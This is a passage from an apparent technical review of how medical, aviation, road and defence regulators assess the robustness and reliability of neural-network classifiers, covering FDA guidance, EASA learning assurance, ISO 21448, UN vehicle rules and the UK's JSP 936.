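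In the last row, several recordings come from the same patient. The FDA warns that ignoring this makes confidence intervals too narrow. If errors on the same patient's recordings have a correlation of 0.5, the formula from the previous section gives 200 recordings an effective sample size of about 67, and the device would miss the 90% goal.

None of these figures measures robustness separately. They reflect whatever disturbances were in the recordings, so a test set with many walking patients gives some evidence about movement noise. But two networks could each detect 190 of the 200 cases, and one might lose most of those detections after a change of 0.02 millivolts while the other kept them all. To tell them apart, the developer would need to alter the recordings, for example by adding noise measured from loose electrodes, and count how many detections remain. The developer would also need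 recordings without atrial fibrillation, because sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms.

### Robustness, repeatability and tampering

The FDA asks manufacturers to assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. For a heart monitor, these could include a poorly placed electrode, a new model of recorder or a patient who climbs stairs. Local robustness instead defines the changes to test by a mathematical distance from the original input. Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer still has to decide which changes are foreseeable and how severe the tests should be.

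The draft also describes precision studies, which measure how much a device's output varies when someone repeats a measurement on the same patient. Repeatability studies keep the same operator and device, while reproducibility studies use different operators or devices. The FDA suggests summarising the variation as a standard deviation and a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

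A developer needs to know how often a device's decision changes between recordings from the same patient, as well as how much its score varies. Suppose three recordings from one patient receive atrial fibrillation scores of 0.62, 0.66 and 0.70. The standard deviation is 0.04 and the coefficient of variation is only about 6%, but a device that reports atrial fibrillation above 0.65 would give one negative result and two positive ones.

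Repeated recordings have an advantage over mathematical perturbations because every difference between them arose in actual use. However, they cannot always be obtained for sequence models. The FDA notes that a precision study may be impossible for a monitor that tracks a patient's changing condition, because nobody can observe the same state twice. For devices that monitor data over time and need periodic recalibration, it suggests studying stability and how well the output follows real changes.

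Deliberate tampering comes under cybersecurity. The FDA lists model evasion, its term for attacks with adversarial examples, among the threats that manufacturers should consider. It suggests adversarial training and strict input checks as defences. It also asks manufacturers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy these defences cause. Dong and colleagues measured such a loss in the experiments described earlier.

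The draft recommends at least penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system, and fuzz testing, which feeds it malformed inputs. Both help find security flaws in software. But an adversarial ECG can be a correctly formatted trace with plausible voltages, so fuzz testing may well miss it. Researchers have built such traces for ECG classifiers. A developer who wants evidence of how a network handles them needs a search or a proof that targets the network itself.

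### Monitoring after release

As the FDA uses the term, a monitoring plan describes how the manufacturer will detect changes in performance and their causes, such as new patient groups, shifts in input data or faults that corrupt the data. It also covers how the manufacturer will update the device and inform users. Clinical models can lose accuracy at new hospitals, so monitoring may have to begin at each new site.

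The law requires less than the general argument for life-cycle evidence suggests. The FDA generally does not require a performance monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission unless the rules for that type of device do. It may require one in a De Novo decision or as a condition of premarket approval. Since most AI devices have used the 510(k) route, many manufacturers can choose whether to include a plan, though they must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

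Such reports are a poor measure of sensitivity, because a patient with a missed arrhythmia may never learn of it. To measure sensitivity in use, clinicians have to review recordings that the network labelled normal. If 2% of recordings contain atrial fibrillation, they would need to read about 10,000 randomly chosen recordings to find 200 true cases. A manufacturer can track shifts in the input signals far more cheaply, but a shift does not show whether errors have increased.

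Hospitals and manufacturers also have to settle who does the monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that hospitals and medical groups responding to a 2025 FDA request for comments supported monitoring but said manufacturers should be responsible for it. Many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate these devices. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance after deployment.

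### Predetermined change control plans

Regulators have traditionally expected a device to stay much the same after authorisation, and significant changes often need a new submission. But developers may want to retrain neural networks every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review planned changes in advance. The Congressional Research Service says that Congress authorised these plans in 2022 and that the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025, reissuing guidance from December 2024. The FDA had already accepted the first plans in 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington.

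A plan describes the intended modifications, their benefits and risks, and the protocol for developing and testing them. An ECG manufacturer might plan to retrain its network once a year and to support a new electrode patch. The protocol could require that the lower confidence limit for sensitivity stay above 90% on patients from new sites, and that the network keep a stated share of its detections when recorded movement noise is added to the ECG. If an update failed either test, the manufacturer would keep the old version. A change outside the plan, such as adding a new diagnosis, could still require a new submission.

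The plan removes a regulatory step, but the manufacturer has to produce new evidence for each update, because earlier proofs and failure-free demands apply only to the old network. Reusing test data also weakens the evidence. If a manufacturer judges every update on the same 200 recordings and releases only the versions that pass, it gradually selects networks that suit those recordings. A careful protocol would therefore include new test data.

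### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI produces open-ended output such as text or images, so the term covers a system that writes free-text ECG reports but not a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of heart rhythms. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative device. In August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not set policy, and invited comments until 19 October.

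According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the US discussion paper starts from the premise that nobody can practically test every conceivable input. This is also true of an ECG classifier that reads 2,500 voltages, but the classifier's output is easier to check. A tester can compare its rhythm label with a cardiologist's, whereas two correct generated reports may use quite different words.

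The FDA is considering a two-stage approach that resembles the assessment of doctors, who qualify without facing every possible case. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the first stage, benchmarking, as a non-clinical test of clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour and the ability to generalise. The second, clinical confirmation, would check the device under clinical or realistic conditions. Options include tests on stored patient data, a prospective study that follows new patients, and shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it.

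Adversarial examples, discussed in earlier sections, weaken the comparison with doctors. An examiner can assume that a doctor who reads one ECG correctly will read an almost identical one the same way, but a neural network may not. The clinical stage would sample realistic variation, but neither stage would rule out such failures unless it included tests for them.

The amount of evidence would depend on two kinds of risk: how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA also draws attention to signal-processing functions, because users may be unable to judge whether an output is correct. A patient who sees only the words "normal rhythm" cannot check them. Covington objects that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each level of risk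 would bring, or how the levels relate to existing device classes.

Lenz makes a more basic criticism. A test needs acceptance criteria, which manufacturers normally derive from design requirements. The paper does not explain how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary, and Lenz argues that this question should come first.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards were stronger. Lenz says the agency has raised this idea before but has been reluctant to act on it. The approach makes sense where errors are found quickly and do limited harm. It is harder to defend for a heart monitor that works alone, because patients bear the risk during the monitoring period and missed arrhythmias may go unnoticed.

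More than 500 comments had arrived by the time the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) published *GenAI*, a report that describes competing views. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the framework of two kinds of risk but wants the FDA to refine it. The Chamber warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful devices and discourage investment.

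Another disagreement, over the FDA's legal powers, began before the paper appeared. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, considered the agency's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market. Lawyers also disagree about the new proposals. Lenz thinks the pre-release proposals fit existing processes but the monitoring proposals may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach as a whole would almost certainly require new law.

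### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout the system's life. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within them or their surroundings. Providers can use measures such as backup systems and fail-safe plans to achieve this. The article covers attacks separately, including adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data. Providers must also state accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

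As passed, the Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. This includes most diagnostic software, and so most ECG classifiers. The Act's duties for high-risk devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed applying the Act's requirements to medical devices only indirectly, through later rules under device law.

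Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum score and does not list the disturbances a device must withstand. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this detail, and a manufacturer that follows one is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards, and the Commission gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the duties. Where no harmonised standard covers robustness, the manufacturer of an ECG classifier has to choose its own noise levels, attacks and pass marks, and persuade the assessor that they are adequate.

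## What aviation and road authorities ask for

Makers of ECG classifiers have few detailed robustness standards to follow. Aircraft makers have detailed software standards, but committees designed them for hand-written programs.

### Why existing aviation standards do not fit

Under DO-178C, engineers trace each line of code to a requirement. In the reverse-thrust program described earlier, the line that checks for weight on the wheels exists because a requirement calls for it. A line that traces to no requirement might do something nobody intended, so engineers have to justify it or remove it.

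A trained network offers nothing comparable to trace, because its behaviour comes from data and no single weight implements the rule that a certain moving speck is another aircraft. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment), examined this problem in a statement of concerns, *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the aircraft industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports the committee's conclusion that traditional methods cannot give enough confidence on their own.

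Structural coverage is one of the methods that fail, because a single test can reach 100%, as Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out. Criteria with thresholds, such as those in DeepGauge and TESTRNN, avoid this problem, but the paper does not mention them in its account of the evidence authorities expect.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with learning assurance, which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model meets its requirements, works on new data and is robust enough.

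Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, which runs down from system requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight software, added a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Their first joint project, in 2019 and 2020, studied a network that guides landings. The second studied one that detects other aircraft in camera images, and Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps:

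1. **Requirements.** Engineers derive the network's tasks and operating conditions from the requirements for the whole system.
2. **Data management.** They collect, label and prepare separate data for training, validation and testing.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they choose the performance measures, the candidate designs, the rule for selecting among them and the computing environment.
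4. **Model training.** They train the candidates and compare them on the validation data until they have a best one.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run the chosen model on the test data, estimate its performance on new inputs and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. **Model implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check the accuracy, running time and memory use of the converted model.
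8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They confirm that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.
9. **Requirements verification.** They test the complete system in the ordinary way.

The operating conditions in step 1 form the operational design domain (ODD). For the traffic detector, the ODD might specify daylight, at least five kilometres of visibility and certain kinds of aircraft. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 journal paper, treats the ODD as crucial to the developer's argument because it also guides the choice of data, and cites EASA's guidance for this role. The ODD for a sequence model also needs limits on timing. If the system may lose a track for up to half a second, the training and test data should contain such gaps.

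Step 8 is the one most likely to expose a fault like the hospital hum in the ECG example.

Steps 6 and 7 matter because the aircraft may run a slightly different network from the one the developers tested. Suppose the developers save memory by storing each weight as one of 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. This rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004, which could shift the sum in a neuron with 100 inputs of size up to 1 by about 0.4. A robustness proof for the original network therefore does not cover the converted one. EASA wants applicants to document such changes and show that they do not degrade the model's behaviour.

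Even if the conversion is correct, the aircraft may encounter inputs unlike the development data. Cima and colleagues therefore discuss runtime monitoring, in which a separate function checks whether each input fits the distribution identified during development. They regard this fit as a prerequisite for performance guarantees on new data.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on the data its developers used. EASA's guidance asks applicants for bounds in figures. A basic one from learning theory holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every network $f$ in a set $F$ at once:

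$$R(f) \leq \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |F| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R(f)$ is the true error rate, $\hat{R}(f)$ is the error rate on $n$ independent training examples, and $|F|$ is the number of different networks that training could have produced.

That number is enormous for a network of useful size. A network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each has $2^{3{,}200{,}000}$ possible settings. With a million examples and 95% confidence, the square root is 1.05, so the bound allows the true error rate to exceed the training error rate by up to 105 percentage points. This is uninformative, because two error rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points. Reducing the allowance to one percentage point would take about 11 billion examples.

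The bound is so loose because it has to hold for the worst network in the set, including networks that have only memorised the training data. Training on sensible labels seldom produces such a network, but the formula does not account for this. Better methods take into account the result of training. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used one to guarantee an error rate below about 16% for a network that sorts handwritten digits into two groups. Its measured test error was about 3%. This was progress, but a factor of five is still a large gap for a safety argument.

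Test data not used in training give a much tighter result. Once the network is fixed, $F$ has one member and $\ln|F|$ is zero, so 10,000 independent test recordings reduce the allowance to 1.2 percentage points. If the developers try 20 networks on the same recordings and keep the best, $F$ has 20 members and the allowance rises to 1.7 points. Cima and colleagues warn that such repeated use of test data invalidates the guarantee unless developers control it carefully.

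EASA therefore expects both extensive testing and theory. It also funded a research project, MLEAP, which looked for practical ways to meet the requirement. But neither kind of bound establishes local robustness, because both concern the average error over inputs from one distribution. A network with an average error of 1% could still have an adversarial example close to every input it classifies correctly.

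### EASA's proposal of November 2025

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the rulemaking group included the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing, Thales and Amazon.

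EASA sorts AI systems by how they divide authority between people and machines. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by highlighting nearby aircraft on a display. Level 2 systems work in a team with a person. Level 3 covers advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent. Each level has two sublevels, A and B. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2.

EASA's terms of reference for its AI rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the second issue of the agency's AI concept paper. The objectives in that paper are therefore the best guide to what an applicant has to show. They require suitable performance measures and validation on independent data that reflect operating conditions. They also treat robustness as both resilience to small changes in the input and acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions.

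Engineers usually call the first property stability. For a model $f$ and limits $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, it means that

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert < \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert < \varepsilon$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ in the ODD. This is broader than local robustness, which concerns one input, but it leaves out the true answer, so applicants need separate evidence of accuracy. A classifier also has to change its decision somewhere between "aircraft" and "no aircraft". For classifiers, an engineer can therefore require the scores to change gradually, but cannot require the decision to stay the same around every possible input.

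Adverse conditions could include glare, rain on the lens or a failing sensor. They need separate tests because they usually change the input far more than the small $\delta$ in a stability requirement. The applicant has to consider both the trained model and the version on the aircraft, since conversion may affect stability or robustness to adverse conditions.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe acceptable evidence as testing on varied and difficult data together with theoretical analysis, such as robustness guarantees. EASA is exploring formal proof, runtime monitors and automatically generated tests as further means of compliance. Neuron coverage has no stated role in this account. Coverage of the code that runs the network still matters under DO-178C, but less than one might expect, because EASA limits which systems it will consider.

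DO-178C requires evidence for software at Levels A to D. Level A is the strictest, and Level D covers software whose failure has only a minor effect. EASA will initially accept only systems whose machine-learning parts contain no item at Level A or B. It also requires the learning to be supervised and to take place before the system enters service. At Level C, DO-178C requires tests to execute every program statement, which one input may achieve for a simple network. It requires no structural coverage at Level D, and requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) only at Level A.

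The restriction also makes it more realistic to gather statistical evidence. For large aeroplanes, the usual limits are about one minor failure in 1,000 flight hours and one major failure in 100,000. By the zero-failure bound, testers would need 3,000 hours without a minor failure, which a fleet could accumulate easily, or 300,000 hours without a major one, which it could accumulate with effort.

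The consultation ended in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments. The second proposal, planned for 2026, was also still to come. It is to adapt the rules for airworthiness, flight operations, air traffic management and other fields. EASA (2026) also consulted until 12 August on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

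Before the rules are final, EASA can approve individual systems by setting special conditions for them. Its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said an AI system for detecting traffic might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

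Manufacturers want one standard that both EASA and the FAA accept, as they have for conventional software. The committee behind the statement of concerns is writing it under two numbers, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked cases are due in June 2027.

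The draft uses learning assurance and a W-shaped process much like EASA's. It addresses robustness through the requirements that the developer writes for the machine-learning component. The developer checks that these are complete and suitable, shows that the trained model meets them, and then shows that the model keeps its performance on the aircraft's hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe no common disturbance size or pass mark. A developer could therefore correctly show that a model meets a weak requirement without providing useful evidence of robustness, unless the reviewers challenge that requirement.

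The committee has also worked on formal methods. EUROCAE (2025) announced a video in which Cofer, who sits on the committee, discusses their use in the standard. Formal methods would probably help most with networks like ACAS Xu that have a few physical inputs.

The first edition of the standard will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA worries that the standard may arrive too late to support its rules. More fundamentally, the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network.

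### The FAA's approach

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's proposal. It agrees on evidence with each applicant in a document called an issue paper and intends to write general guidance from that experience. Its 2024 roadmap separates learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to adapt, and prioritizes learned AI. An LSTM can qualify as learned AI because its weights stay fixed even though its hidden state changes with each input.

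Collins Aerospace used this route for a network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described the network's design and ODD, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA accepted the method of compliance in an issue paper. The function is at Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

This precedent is encouraging, but it was an easy case because the network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed too much computing power. Engineers can run that algorithm on the ground to get a reference answer for as many test inputs as they like, whereas the developer of a pedestrian predictor has no algorithm that gives the right answer.

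In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system:

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the development data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD and outside it |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions |
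| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data cover the range of valid inputs |

Sensitivity comes closest to local robustness. If a one-knot error in the measured wind moves the recommended altitude by 20 feet, a pilot could ignore the change, but a jump of 4,000 feet would be a reason to reject the network. Data completeness is practical to check for a function with a few numerical inputs, because engineers can divide each input's range into intervals and look for gaps, but it is much harder to check for a sequence of images.

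Both sides of the dispute over process and product have good arguments. Aviation came to rely on disciplined development because low failure rates are hard to measure. However, that reliance rests on decades of experience with hand-written software. Nobody has comparable experience showing that a carefully managed training process produces a safe network, so the FAA has reason to want direct evidence about the trained network. In 2026 the two agencies agreed to harmonise their approval of advanced technologies, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026). Until they do, a manufacturer may need to prepare two sets of evidence.

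### Road hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even when every part works as designed.

In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

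ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers aim to make the two hazardous groups acceptably small. For known hazards, engineers identify the triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual gait, then change the design and test it again. They look for unknown hazards using simulation, varied scenarios and long drives. Adversarial tests can help find them, but a robustness proof around a recorded track covers only variations of a scenario the developer already has.

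The developer also sets an acceptance criterion and a validation target. For example, the criterion might allow one dangerous braking event in 100,000 hours of driving. The zero-failure bound would then give a target of 300,000 hours without such an event. The standard does not supply these figures, so a reviewer has to judge whether they are strict enough.

ISO/PAS 8800, which followed in December 2024, applies this thinking to AI components. PAS stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) places ISO/PAS 8800 among the emerging standards that extend assurance methods to autonomous systems. The specification links safety requirements for the vehicle to requirements for the AI component and its data, and then to testing, an assurance argument and monitoring in use. A developer could use it to turn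 "do not hit pedestrians" into limits on a trajectory predictor's errors, for example by distance and time to collision.

UL 4600, a US standard from 2020, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists many hazards and questions that the case must address, including some about machine learning, but it does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for driving. It also requires safety performance indicators, which check whether the case's assumptions hold once the vehicle is in use. If a safety case assumes that the predictor fails to predict a pedestrian's turn at most once in 10,000 encounters, the operator has to count the failures and re-examine the case when they exceed that rate.

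### What UN, US and UK rules require

These road standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The first binding UN rules for automated driving, Regulation No. 157 of 2021, cover systems that keep a car in its lane. The regulation's guidance describes a model of a careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g.

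This model gives testers a pass/fail criterion for certain crashes. If another car cuts in while travelling 20 kilometres per hour more slowly, the careful driver needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid hitting it. The automated system should therefore avoid a crash at any larger gap. No comparable formula exists for a child who might step off the kerb.

A newer UN regulation covers automated driving systems more generally. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved its text in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The text requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and a safety case, which assessors check with tests on tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must also monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems. It is up to the manufacturer to explain how evidence such as proofs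 or perturbation tests supports its safety case.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. None of these standards measures how well an automated system drives, so a manufacturer can certify a robotaxi with ordinary controls without submitting any evidence about its neural networks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires reports of certain crashes and can investigate defects and seek recalls. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme that would include independent assessment, but this created no general duty to obtain approval. States add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for testing and deployment.

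The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 introduces a system for authorising automated vehicles before use, which the government plans to have fully in place in the second half of 2027. The safety principles under the Act must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than the average human crash rate used for comparison in most fleet data. Later regulations and guidance have to settle what evidence will show that a company has met the standard.

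| Authority | Claim | Main evidence | Assessor | Duties after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | The system meets its safety requirements throughout its ODD | Learning assurance, tests, analysis of robustness and generalisation | EASA | Record data, assess safety in service, analyse changes to the model or hardware |
| FAA | The function is safe for its intended use | Evidence agreed in an issue paper, with emphasis on the deployed model | FAA | Report failures, obtain approval for significant changes |
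| UN regulation | The system poses no unreasonable risk | Safety case, audit, track and road tests | National approval authority or its technical service | Monitor vehicles, report problems, control updates |
| US road rules | The vehicle meets federal standards, which do not measure automated driving skill | The manufacturer's own certification, plus any state permit evidence | Manufacturer, with NHTSA acting on defects | Report certain crashes, recall unsafe vehicles |
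| UK Act | The vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Evidence for authorisation, with details left to later rules | Government authorities | Keep meeting the authorisation conditions, share safety data |

This evidence is hardest to keep valid after a software update. EASA asks for an impact analysis when an applicant changes the aircraft computer, even if the network stays the same. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a carmaker must assess whether an update affects an approved function and, if so, return to the approval authority. A US robotaxi company has no federal approval to extend, so it usually decides for itself whether a retrained predictor needs new proofs, repeat operational tests or only a comparison with the old version.

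## What defence organisations ask for in sensing systems

Medical and transport authorities treat sabotage as one risk among many, but it is part of ordinary use in defence sensing because the owner of a vessel or aircraft often does not want the network to recognise it.

Passive sonar detects the sound of other vessels, and active sonar sends out pulses and detects their echoes. A ship's engines and propeller make sounds that repeat as the shaft turns, so a sequence model that processes several seconds of sound can pick up a rhythm that no single frame shows. Radar networks use similar patterns, such as the regular flutter that a small drone's rotors cause in the frequency of its echo, which helps to tell it from a bird. On land, networks classify engine noise and gunfire picked up by microphones. The network's output usually goes to an operator or to tracking software.

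### Scarce recordings, changing equipment and secrecy

A navy cannot arrange more passages by a foreign submarine the way an ECG developer can recruit more patients. Suppose it has 12 test recordings of one class of submarine, each from a separate passage, and the network identifies all of them. By the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound, this result rules out only miss rates above 22%, with 95% confidence. If the recordings came from just two boats, and the network's errors depended entirely on the boat, that limit would rise to 78%.

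Public data are scarce too. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduces more than 190,000 radar images of 40 vehicle types. It describes MSTAR, a collection from the 1990s, as the only earlier one for vehicles. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture. The paper compares 15 recognition methods in seven settings, some of which change the scene or the viewing angle between training and testing.

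An older experiment on MSTAR shows why such changes matter. In 2016 Chen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on images taken with the radar angled 17 degrees downward. It correctly identified 99.13% of images taken at 15 degrees, which showed ten vehicle types. In a separate test at 30 degrees, the same design identified 96.12% correctly, an error rate more than four times as high, even though there were only four types to distinguish. Li and colleagues warned in 2023 that the background in MSTAR images correlates with the vehicle type. A network can therefore score well partly by recognising the ground, much as an ECG network might learn one hospital's electrical hum.

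Equipment and surroundings also change. A new underwater microphone alters the recorded sound, as do changes in water temperature or depth. The European Defence Agency's *Toolkits and Frameworks* warns that developers build models in test environments cut off from real conditions and from the larger systems they will be part of.

Secrecy limits who can check the results. Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a model trained on classified data has at least the same classification as the data. Outside researchers can repeat an experiment on MSTAR, but not one on a navy's submarine recordings.

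### How an opponent changes the value of evidence

A statistical estimate assumes that inputs will keep arriving with the same frequencies as before. Bad weather does not seek out a network's weaknesses, but an opponent will. Consider a sonar classifier with these invented error rates:

| Condition | Share of trials | Misclassified | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet water | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
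| Heavy rain | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.0018 |
| Dense shipping | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.0040 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0066 |

In trials, the network misclassifies 0.66% of contacts. An opponent who could choose the conditions of every encounter would choose dense shipping, and the error rate would be 20%, about 30 times the measured figure. If the opponent controls only a share $q$ of encounters, the rate is

$$\lambda_q = (1-q)\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i + q\,\max_i \lambda_i$$

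where $Op_i$ is the share of condition $i$ in the trials and $\lambda_i$ is its error rate. With $q$ at 0.1, the network would still misclassify 2.6% of contacts, about four times the measured rate.

Even 20% may be too low, because it is an average over the signals that happened to occur in dense shipping. An opponent who can also alter the signal needs only one version that the network gets wrong. The assessor then has to determine whether the opponent could produce such a version, however rarely it would occur by chance.

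A run of 30,000 contacts without an error supports a claim of fewer than 1 error in 10,000 only if future contacts follow the same distribution. Failures are also not independent when every ship in a fleet carries the same network, because a weakness that an opponent discovers on one ship exists on all of them. Years of good results may give no warning of such a weakness.

Proofs become more valuable in these conditions because a proof covers every signal in its region, however unlikely. The developer still has to choose the region, which should include whatever the opponent can do. That choice relies on an intelligence estimate that may be wrong or out of date. If a verifier certifies 83% of test recordings, an opponent may be able to concentrate on situations like the other 17%. Current proofs for sound also cover only very small disturbances, as the results for spoken commands showed.

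A coverage figure remains valid when there is an opponent, because coverage does not depend on how often inputs occur, but it does not measure how much effort the opponent would need to find a failure. Debug testing helps more directly, because an opponent can no longer use a weakness that the developer has found and fixed. Records of where data came from also matter more when there is an opponent, who may tamper with the training data long before anyone deploys the network.

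### What JSP 936 requires

JSP 936 applies to all Ministry of Defence projects that include AI, and it names software that detects and identifies objects in surveillance systems as an example. In JSP 936, robustness means that the AI copes sensibly with "inputs outside of its intended design".

This is almost the opposite of local robustness, which concerns tiny changes to inputs the network should already handle. For example, a sonar classifier might receive the sound of a type of vessel that was absent from its training data. It should report an unknown contact rather than confidently label the vessel a tanker. A proof that small changes to the input never alter the "tanker" label would not show that the network can recognise when a vessel is unfamiliar. Such a proof fits better under the policy's headings of reliability, which means correct operation, and security, which includes protection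 against adversaries.

The policy uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. The main provisions on evidence are:

| Subject | Provision | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Test across the whole ODD, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases | Must |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Demonstrate safe behaviour outside the ODD | Must |
| Opponents | Analyse misleading inputs and poisoned training data | Must |
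| Data | Keep separate training, test and verification data | Must |
| Independence of data | Collect verification data separately from training data where possible | Should |
| Synthetic data | Check it from the viewpoint of the AI, which may use different features from a person | Should |
| Sufficiency of testing | Give evidence such as coverage of the ODD and of the model's internal structure | Should |
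| Use | Monitor both the operating environment and the AI's performance | Must |

The provision on synthetic data matters for sonar and radar because recordings are scarce and simulated signals are an obvious substitute. A simulated echo may look right to an engineer but still contain a regularity that the network learns instead of the target.

JSP 936 also covers equipment that the ministry buys from the civil sector. Project teams must identify how military operating conditions differ from those the equipment was designed for, with particular attention to hostile action, and test whether performance drops. A network that identifies merchant ships for a port authority would therefore need new evidence before a navy used it.

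Structural coverage has a clearer place in the Ministry of Defence's policy than in EASA's approach, but the policy does not specify a criterion or a required percentage. A contractor could report neuron coverage, which may reach 100% with only a few inputs, or the more demanding LSTM measures described earlier. The ministry also lists performance figures and coverage of requirements, so high structural coverage would not be enough on its own.

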